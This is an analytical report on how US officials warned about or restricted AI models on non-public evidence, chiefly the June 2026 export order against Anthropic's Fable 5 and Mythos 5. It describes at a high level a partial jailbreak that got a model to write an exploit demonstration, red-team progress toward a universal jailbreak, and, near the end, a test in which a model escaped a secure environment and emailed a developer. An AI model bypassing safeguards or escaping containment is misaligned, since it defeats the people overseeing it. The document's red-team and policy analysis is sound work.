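# Evidentiary standards for government warnings about AI capabilities that rest on non-public information

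## What is a government warning about AI that rests on non-public information?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the order ended, that it had switched both models off for every customer worldwide because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department published neither the order nor the evidence for it.

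This was one of several occasions in 2026 on which US officials warned about an AI system, or limited its use, based on non-public information. Non-public information is any evidence the public cannot inspect, such as a classified test result, a company's confidential report, a security flaw too dangerous to publish, or a remark made in a meeting. Outsiders then have to judge a claim about what an AI system can do without the evidence that would normally settle it. They can still work out what kind of official act it is, why the evidence is missing, and exactly what the officials are claiming.

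### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A model is the program at the core of an AI product. It has learned from large amounts of data and produces text, computer code or other output on request. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself, so that it refuses certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. A developer can release the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

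A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic adds a milder category, the "minor" jailbreak. Its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks some of these but nothing dangerous. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this category, but it was assessing its own product, and the industry had no agreed scale for checking the rating. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the order. An outsider therefore learns rather little from hearing only that someone has jailbroken a model.

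### Warnings, requests and restrictions

A warning is an official statement that an AI system poses a risk, and it does not require anyone to act. The US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued one on 2 December 2026. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. It contained no technical details, and the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

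A restriction is a binding act that limits who may build, sell, buy or use an AI system. The June order was a restriction. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members understood the order to be an "is informed" letter. This is a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Disobeying the order would have brought financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

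Quieter forms of pressure, such as private advice, fall between the two. In April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to an earlier Mythos model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The public learned of this opposition only through the press. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* drew on a Bloomberg report that cited an unnamed official.

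The other is a request to pause or narrow a release. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI in June 2026 to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

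A request of this kind can work much like a restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that customers needed clearance from the US government before they could use the new model. OpenAI used softer wording, saying it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which leaves open whether officials could veto anyone. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI was under a legal order. But news of the request broke thirteen days after the Anthropic order, and an administration official had told Axios that the order followed a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause its release. The official was unnamed and is the only source for that claim, and Anthropic's public statements about the episode don't mention such an attempt. If the claim is right, a company that receives a polite request has good reason to expect an order if it refuses.

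### Four reasons the evidence stays non-public

Evidence stays non-public for four different reasons, though officials tend to cite "national security" for all of them. A remedy that works for one may not help with another.

Classification is the most familiar reason that information is not public. The state keeps the material secret by law, often to protect how it learned something, and the remedy is to show it to people with security clearance. The Members of Congress offered this when they told Lutnick they would accept a classified roundtable. This remedy does less for a company whose staff hold no clearance. The nearest substitute for them is a gist, a summary of the secret evidence that is full enough for the affected party to answer it.

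Owners of trade secrets withhold information because they fear competitors or have promised their clients confidentiality, and the remedy is to edit out the confidential details. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits, a job-market expert had refused to hand over her private surveys because they were part of her client files. The applicant's lawyer suggested removing the clients' names, but the judge at the hearing declined to order this. Agencies face the problem often enough that the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, adopted a recommendation in December 2020 on protected materials in public rulemaking files.

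Evidence of a security flaw needs different treatment, because editing may not make it safe to publish. The evidence is often the flaw itself, and anyone who can check it can also use it. It can be published later, once defenders have repaired or replaced the weak system. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the companies behind the December disclosures, have withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they consulted the government closely on what to release and when. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Those attacks affected no system in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that protects the internet today, which is probably the main reason for the different treatment.

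A warning can also rest on spoken evidence that nobody wrote down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the evening of the June order, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Clearance, redaction and delay are useless without a document, so somebody has to make a record. Without one, accounts differ even on basic facts. The official who spoke to Axios described a jailbreak of Mythos, whereas Anthropic described a jailbreak of Fable 5.

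One piece of evidence can fall under several of these headings. The June alarm began with a report by researchers at Amazon, another private company. It described a way around a safeguard, and by Anthropic's account the government passed on its contents by word of mouth. Anthropic did review a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, but it had no written statement from the government confirming this.

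### The four claims inside an alarm

"This model is a danger to national security" sounds like one assertion. It usually bundles four:

1. The system can do some harmful thing, X.
2. Its safeguards fail to stop X.
3. Someone is likely to use it for X.
4. The proposed step would reduce the harm.

The first is a capability claim, a claim about what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Different conditions might give a different result. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its new models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". The company added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

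The June case shows how evidence for the second claim can be mistaken for evidence of the first. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. A safeguard had let through something it was supposed to block. Testing whether the model had also given anyone a new power requires giving the same task to other available models or tools and seeing whether Fable 5 adds anything. Anthropic ran such a test and reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including eight it named, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but others with the report could repeat the test.

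Anthropic does not deny that the underlying model is dangerous in the wrong hands. It says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. So the dispute was about whether this particular jailbreak gave access to that ability, and proving that the model had the ability could not settle it.

The third claim is about people, and testing a model reveals little about them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each attack does. In seven of its nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers had the AI systems of the time, and all four factors contributed to the rise. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions because the method is new. *Asymmetry by Design*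 (2025) recommends that developers use a model's capability level as a stand-in for real-world risk, because a full assessment would also need information such as what it costs attackers to adopt the tool, what resources each side has and how large the harm could be. That shortcut is reasonable for a developer deciding whom to give access, but an official who relies on it has assumed the third claim without showing it.

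For the fourth claim the relevant quantity is the harm that the step prevents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI enables, and makes the estimate depend on how a developer releases the model as well as on what the model can do. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is

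100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

Now a new model raises the success rate to 6% and the expected harm to $12 million. The model is capable, its safeguards have failed, and attackers are using it, so the first three claims are true. A ban that deprives every attacker of the model saves $2 million a year. If they all switch to an equally good rival, the ban saves nothing, and it may do net harm if defenders lose a tool they relied on. The official quoted by Axios gave a different reason for the June order, which was to keep the model locked down for a few weeks while the government hardened its own systems. To support that reason, one would want evidence about how quickly the government could harden those systems and whether attackers had other means in the meantime.

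### Standards of proof

In law, a standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before someone may act on it. Four standards recur in discussions of government action, and the table lists them from lowest to highest.

| Standard | Meaning | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, more than a hunch, point towards the claim | Early stages of a criminal investigation |
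| Substantial evidence | A reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate | A court reviewing an agency's finding |
| More likely than not | The claim is more probably true than false | Ordinary civil cases |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Some civil cases with a raised standard |

The third meaning follows Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings*, and the fourth follows the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.7 Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is stricter than all four. According to the legal publisher Nolo, the standard tends to rise with the seriousness of the consequences.

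"Substantial evidence" fits awkwardly into this ladder, and its name is misleading. Courts use it to review an agency's findings, and it does not express a probability that a finding is true. The court asks whether the existing record contains enough evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the agency's conclusion, and the same record can sometimes support two opposite conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that the threshold "is not high", and evidence with undisclosed foundations can meet it. In *Biestek*, six of the nine justices held that the expert's refusal to produce her surveys did not automatically disqualify her testimony, although they thought it would have been more reliable if she had provided the data.

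The other standards don't translate neatly into numbers either. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, which reports how judges quantify these terms, found wide disagreement over reasonable suspicion, so an official who claims to have met that standard hasn't conveyed a particular percentage. It also helps to ask which of the four claims the standard applies to, since officials could have clear and convincing evidence that a jailbreak works but only a suspicion that anyone means to use it.

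### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The December episode provides the best argument for secrecy. Organisations need time to replace widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have strong reasons to hurry, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Anyone who learned the method before then could attack systems that had not yet moved, and a hostile laboratory that learned even the name of a weak algorithm would know where to look. Confidentiality also encourages early reporting, because a company that expected officials to publish its findings at once might well wait before sharing them. But this kind of secrecy becomes less useful over time. Both companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

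Those who favour disclosure argue that secrecy keeps outsiders from catching mistakes. Only people who knew what the Amazon findings were could run comparison tests on them. Secrecy also leaves other developers unable to tell whether their own models would cross the same line. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticises private directives for leaving industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat. It also records speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, after the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The article suggests that public guidance from Commerce could end this speculation.

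A vague warning can itself do damage. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts had assured people there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. Two days later the companies confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public. Neither the people who were alarmed nor those who were calm had seen the findings. ACUS's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973) had already accepted that agencies must often warn the public of danger, but cautioned that their statements can cause "serious and sometimes unfair injury" to those they identify.

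The two cases largely concern different information, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Secrecy is easiest to defend for the details of an attack, but much of what critics ask for is other information. In three of their twelve numbered questions to Lutnick, the Members of Congress asked for technical substance: the factual basis for the risk, the evaluations behind it, and the comparison with other models. The other nine concern matters such as legal authority, dates, who decides, and the criteria for lifting the order, and Commerce could have answered them without describing the jailbreak.

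## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

The Commerce Department kept its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in force for 18 days. Public information about the decision comes mostly from unnamed officials, unnamed people close to Anthropic, the company's own posts and a congressional hearing in July. These sources largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about what officials showed Anthropic and asked it to do, and how the company replied.

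### The weeks before the release

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models well before Fable 5 came out. The company had introduced the first of them in April through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 launch partners, added about 40 more US companies, and then expanded to a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. The administration had opposed an expansion in April but approved this list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

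One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of Mythos access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the NSA wanted the restriction before Amazon found the jailbreak that officials later gave as the reason for it.

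Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same. But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. An official who approves a release has presumably looked at the evidence, which can't be assumed of one who stays silent. A dated letter or email would show whether the government approved the release or only didn't object.

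Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, announced on X that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak and had obtained some harmful output. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this statement was believed to have prompted the American order. Later reports suggested that Amazon had prompted it instead.

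### Amazon's report reaches the government

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested since 2023, and supplies much of its computing. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do a security task that the safeguards should have blocked. They documented the method, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two people familiar with Amazon described what happened next. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

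In that version the warning was spoken and came about almost by accident. But sources told Axios that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, so the government may have had a document by then. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model (cited in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If so, the finding was a response to an official request. Amazon has confirmed none of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

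A source told Reuters that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials. The account changed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround while testing the release.

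Officials would have had good corroboration if six companies had each broken the safeguards independently. If five executives instead called after hearing about Amazon's result, officials had only that result and five opinions about it. The articles do not name the five companies, so outsiders cannot ask them which happened.

The accounts also differ on how much the method unlocked. Fox Business described a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, which would be close to a universal jailbreak. Axios's sources said Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos. Quartz (2026) reported that the researchers had found a way to partially bypass the safeguards. Anthropic also says the bypass was partial, though a partial bypass could still be serious.

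### The NSA's reported review

eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that, before acting, the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising Politico's reporting, adds that Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited this review to Anthropic as "proof". Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, the NSA's review is the only government check of Amazon's work reported to have taken place between Jassy's call and the order.

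The check must have been quick, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and officials were pressing Anthropic to withdraw the models by early Friday afternoon at the latest. In that time, a capable team with a written method could confirm that it worked. Finding out how far the method extended, and whether other models could do the same tasks without it, would take longer. None of the accounts mentions a comparison test by the NSA. The word "proof" may therefore accurately describe the evidence that a safeguard had failed, even if that evidence shows little about the resulting danger.

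The NSA also had interests of its own. The Post reported that it had already been arguing for export controls. But Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the agency was using the latest version of Mythos itself and that the order affected its access. If the NSA was willing to disrupt its own work, it may have believed the threat was real, but the reports do not say whether its leaders expected the disruption.

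### The calls of 12 June

Officials and people close to Anthropic agree that the two sides spoke on Friday before the order and that Anthropic did not withdraw the models, but they agree on little else.

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| When did the talks start? | Officials spoke with the company for hours from early Friday (Axios) | The demand to withdraw came in a call at 1 p.m. (Axios) |
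| Was chief executive Dario Amodei available? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat (Fox Business) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes (Fox Business) |
| What did officials ask for? | A repair of the jailbreak, or withdrawal of the model (David Sacks) | Withdrawal within 90 minutes (Axios) |
| What evidence did they offer? | The NSA's review, as "proof" (The AI Daily Brief) | No details of the threat (Axios) |
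| How did Anthropic answer? | Amodei refused to do either (David Sacks) | The company never refused to fix a problem (Fox Business) |

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and used to be the White House's AI and crypto "czar", was the only person on the administration's side to give a full account under his own name. In a post on X on 13 June, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined to act. He wanted the government to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

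As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks first said that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. He did not claim to have witnessed the calls. His main argument was that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. That is persuasive if the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, but Anthropic denied that it did.

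Politico's reporting, as The AI Daily Brief summarised it, offers a way to reconcile the two sides' accounts. Amodei joined three calls, argued that the bypass was specific and did not point to a broader one, and asked for more time and information. He would not commit to taking the model down, and Bessent warned him that he was making a bad decision. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could fairly call this a refusal, and Anthropic could also fairly say that it had not refused to repair anything.

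Some evidence supports the officials' complaint that the company was dismissive. In a post that evening, Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and the affair a probable misunderstanding. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first said it would do nothing because the problem was not real. But Anthropic later built a repair, which took less than three weeks. Nobody has explained how it could have done so in 90 minutes, so a choice between repairing and withdrawing may in practice have been a demand to withdraw.

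By Friday evening, Anthropic had reviewed the government's "verbal evidence", a written report and a demonstration of the technique, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It did not say who had provided the report or the demonstration, though Amazon, which had already told Anthropic about the finding, is an obvious candidate. Anthropic could therefore argue about the substance that night, but the evidence it had seen may not have been the same evidence the officials had relied on.

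There may have been two documents. Anthropic gave a report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive who publicly sided with the company. Axios called it the Amazon report, but Matteo Wong's article in The Atlantic, *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, called it the White House's report. A White House spokesperson told Wong that the jailbreak was "very serious" but that the details were classified. Anthropic is very unlikely to have given classified material to an outside expert, so if the spokesperson was right, the government probably had something beyond the report that Moussouris read, most likely the NSA's review.

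### The letter and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline would have run out. Quartz reported that President Trump had personally authorised the restrictions. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States.

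Reporters who obtained copies of Lutnick's letter described his reasons differently. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, says he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says he gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited export laws covering technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both descriptions can be true, because Lutnick seems to have named the kind of user he feared without giving any facts to show that such a user was likely to obtain the models. Legal experts immediately questioned whether the powers he cited covered the restrictions.

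Lutnick's stated reason concerned who might use the models, while officials told reporters about a broken safeguard. The two reasons could be connected. If the bypass had opened Mythos's full abilities to anyone with a Fable 5 account, a foreign intelligence officer could have signed up as an ordinary customer and used them. But in Reuters' account of the letter, the jailbreak comes up only in Anthropic's description of what the government had told the company.

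The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported a further reason in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter told him that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish how the White House had learned this, which group it was, or how it had got in. Anthropic said officials had not raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

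A day later, Nolan cited the same outlet for the stronger claim that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, describes access to Mythos but does not tie it to the jailbreak. Nolan's version would connect the jailbreak to a hostile user, a connection missing from the rest of the public evidence.

By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order covered many of Anthropic's employees as well as its customers. Axios reported that developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, some of them Chinese.

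### Partial clearance and the lifting of the controls

Talks began at once. Lutnick and Cairncross spoke on Saturday with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. Senior technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, with Cairncross present. By Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

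One difficulty was that officials were inconsistent about what would end the restrictions. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix one jailbreak. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government insisted on guardrails that nobody could get around, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible for any developer at present. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that, failing that, Anthropic might simply need to change its attitude. Anthropic could meet the first condition through engineering and the third through diplomacy, but it had no known way to meet the second.

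On Friday 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Before the order, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He did not describe the safeguards in the passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps had satisfied the government.

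Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Commerce cleared Mythos 5 first, even though it has fewer safeguards. The protections that Lutnick found adequate were therefore probably controls on who could use the model, such as vetting the organisations on the list. That fits the fear of foreign military users in his first letter better than it fits a concern about one jailbreak.

Fable 5 stayed offline over the weekend. A day after the partial clearance, Axios reported that other agencies had judged the model safe to release but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. So the government was somewhat divided, or at least its agencies were moving at different speeds, two weeks after officials had called the danger urgent.

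Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, according to Anthropic, the controls ended after it put new safeguards in place. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff and computing power for joint testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Axios was told that Bessent and Lutnick had helped calm the dispute, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei had reduced friction by keeping a low profile. It is therefore hard to say how much the new safeguards contributed to the outcome.

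### Anthropic's tests and its new classifier

On 30 June Anthropic published its fullest answer to the Amazon report, including the results of its comparison tests. The models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic named eight models that reproduced the one exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so its success suggests that the demonstration was not difficult.

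Anthropic, which had the most to gain from these results, did not report how many attempts each model needed, how often it succeeded or how much guidance it received. These details matter because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed the underlying research and agreed with Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. His expert opinion offers some outside support, but he was reviewing the research, not repeating the tests.

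Even flawless tests would have been limited, because Anthropic compared models only on the tasks in the report. It showed that other models could produce what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it didn't rule out that the same technique could have obtained something worse on a harder target. The company says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached only routine defensive work. To check that, an independent tester would have to apply the technique to progressively harder tasks and see where the safeguards held. The NSA may have done some of this testing, and its results could support either side.

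Anthropic also trained a new classifier with the government's help, and reported that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the specific method in Amazon's report, not to variations on it or unrelated methods. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Users cannot tell from this whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, since blocking a harmless technique 99% of the time would not justify much inconvenience.

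Since the repair, Fable 5 has passed any request its classifier blocks to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit demonstration. The repair could have removed a real danger only if those tests missed something. If the tests are sound, the repair took little away from an attacker, and the company made it mainly to resolve the dispute.

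### Kessler's testimony and the missing evaluations

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, publicly answered questions about the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's warning, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, S&P Global (2026) reported, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI, the department's AI testing unit.

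Kessler's answer doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier accounts, since Jassy's call could have prompted an evaluation without being the basis for the decision. But the timing is a problem. If CAISI evaluated the risk after the call, it had about a day to do so. If it relied on tests from before the launch, the government already had those results when, by Anthropic's account, it approved the release or at least allowed it. Something must then have changed the government's mind, and the only new evidence anyone has described is the jailbreak.

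The officials also cited different agencies. Those who spoke to Amodei in June reportedly relied on the NSA, part of the Defense Department, while Kessler in July referred to a unit of Commerce. Both agencies may have contributed. Kessler said, however, that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because formal sign-off by the State, Defense and Energy departments applies to licences, not to letters of this kind. If the June reports are accurate, the Defense Department was still involved, because the NSA checked the evidence before the order and the Pentagon later held up Fable 5's return.

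CAISI's conclusions are known mainly through Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Neither CAISI nor the NSA appears to have published a report of its own findings before Kessler testified. Anthropic did not say when CAISI ran its tests or what they measured. If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, Kessler was supporting the order by citing an evaluator that considered the safeguards strong, although officials had justified the order by saying they were weak. If CAISI formed the view later, its judgment helps explain why the controls ended, but not why officials imposed them.

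### What the evidence establishes about the four claims

The claim about capability is the least disputed. Anthropic accepts that Mythos was unusually powerful, and an official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Neither the NSA's nor CAISI's measurements were available to show how far Mythos exceeded other models.

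Anthropic accepts that at least one safeguard failed. It is unresolved whether the failure gave access to anything dangerous. Anthropic's comparison tests are evidence that it did not, and the officials who called the bypass serious have published nothing to weigh against those tests.

AISI's statement of 9 June is awkward for Anthropic. The company could truthfully say on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since AISI had claimed only progress toward one. But on 30 June it wrote that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, although AISI had announced that its testers obtained malicious responses. AISI may have tested under conditions that ordinary users did not have, or Anthropic may have judged the responses harmless. Anthropic did not explain in its post how it rated them. AISI's work might have been better evidence than Amazon's that Fable 5's safeguards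 were weak, but the officials quoted in the press relied on Amazon's.

The evidence that someone was likely to misuse the models consists of suspicions and one confirmed type of weakness. Lutnick said he feared use by foreign military intelligence services, but there was no public evidence that any of them had tried. Tom's Hardware reported that unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model in April. That incident and the cases of the telecoms company and the alleged China-linked group all concern access to Mythos, so they support tighter control over who receives that model. They don't show that anyone was using the jailbreak to get dangerous help from Fable 5, and an official would have needed separate evidence to justify keeping Fable 5 offline.

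The public evidence is weakest for the claim that the order would reduce harm. Anthropic already barred use from within China, so the order mainly affected allies, foreign nationals in the United States and, because of the shutdown, American customers. Some of those customers were defenders trying to repair their own systems. Nextgov noted that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show similar hacking abilities, which would limit how long any American restriction could keep such abilities from an adversary. The order may still have given the government time to harden its networks, as one official said it was meant to, but no agency has publicly said what it hardened in those 18 days.

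Kessler told the committee at the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. This effect on other developers is another possible benefit of an order, and an order can have it whether or not the jailbreak behind it was dangerous.

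## How have governments warned about AI capabilities without publishing the evidence?

US officials raised alarms about AI before and after the June order, without openly ordering anyone to act. In April 2026 they were worried about the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview could find, and in December they warned that AI had found weaknesses in encryption.

### The April briefings on Claude Mythos Preview

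In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs about Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic was also briefing officials and Congress. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their newest models' hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had briefed several congressional committees that week, as well as the White House.

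Anthropic had already made much of the underlying claim publicly. According to the lawyer Katherine Forrest's *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026), Anthropic first described the model on 7 April and said it was withholding the model from the general public because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in every operating system and every browser. In one test, researchers asked the model to escape from a secure environment, and it did, then emailed one of its developers. Anthropic set all this out in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

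Anyone could read the system card, but few outside Project Glasswing, whose members included banks, could repeat the tests. Banks with access could run Mythos Preview on their own software and see what it found instead of relying on the Treasury Secretary's word, while other banks had to trust Anthropic or the officials.

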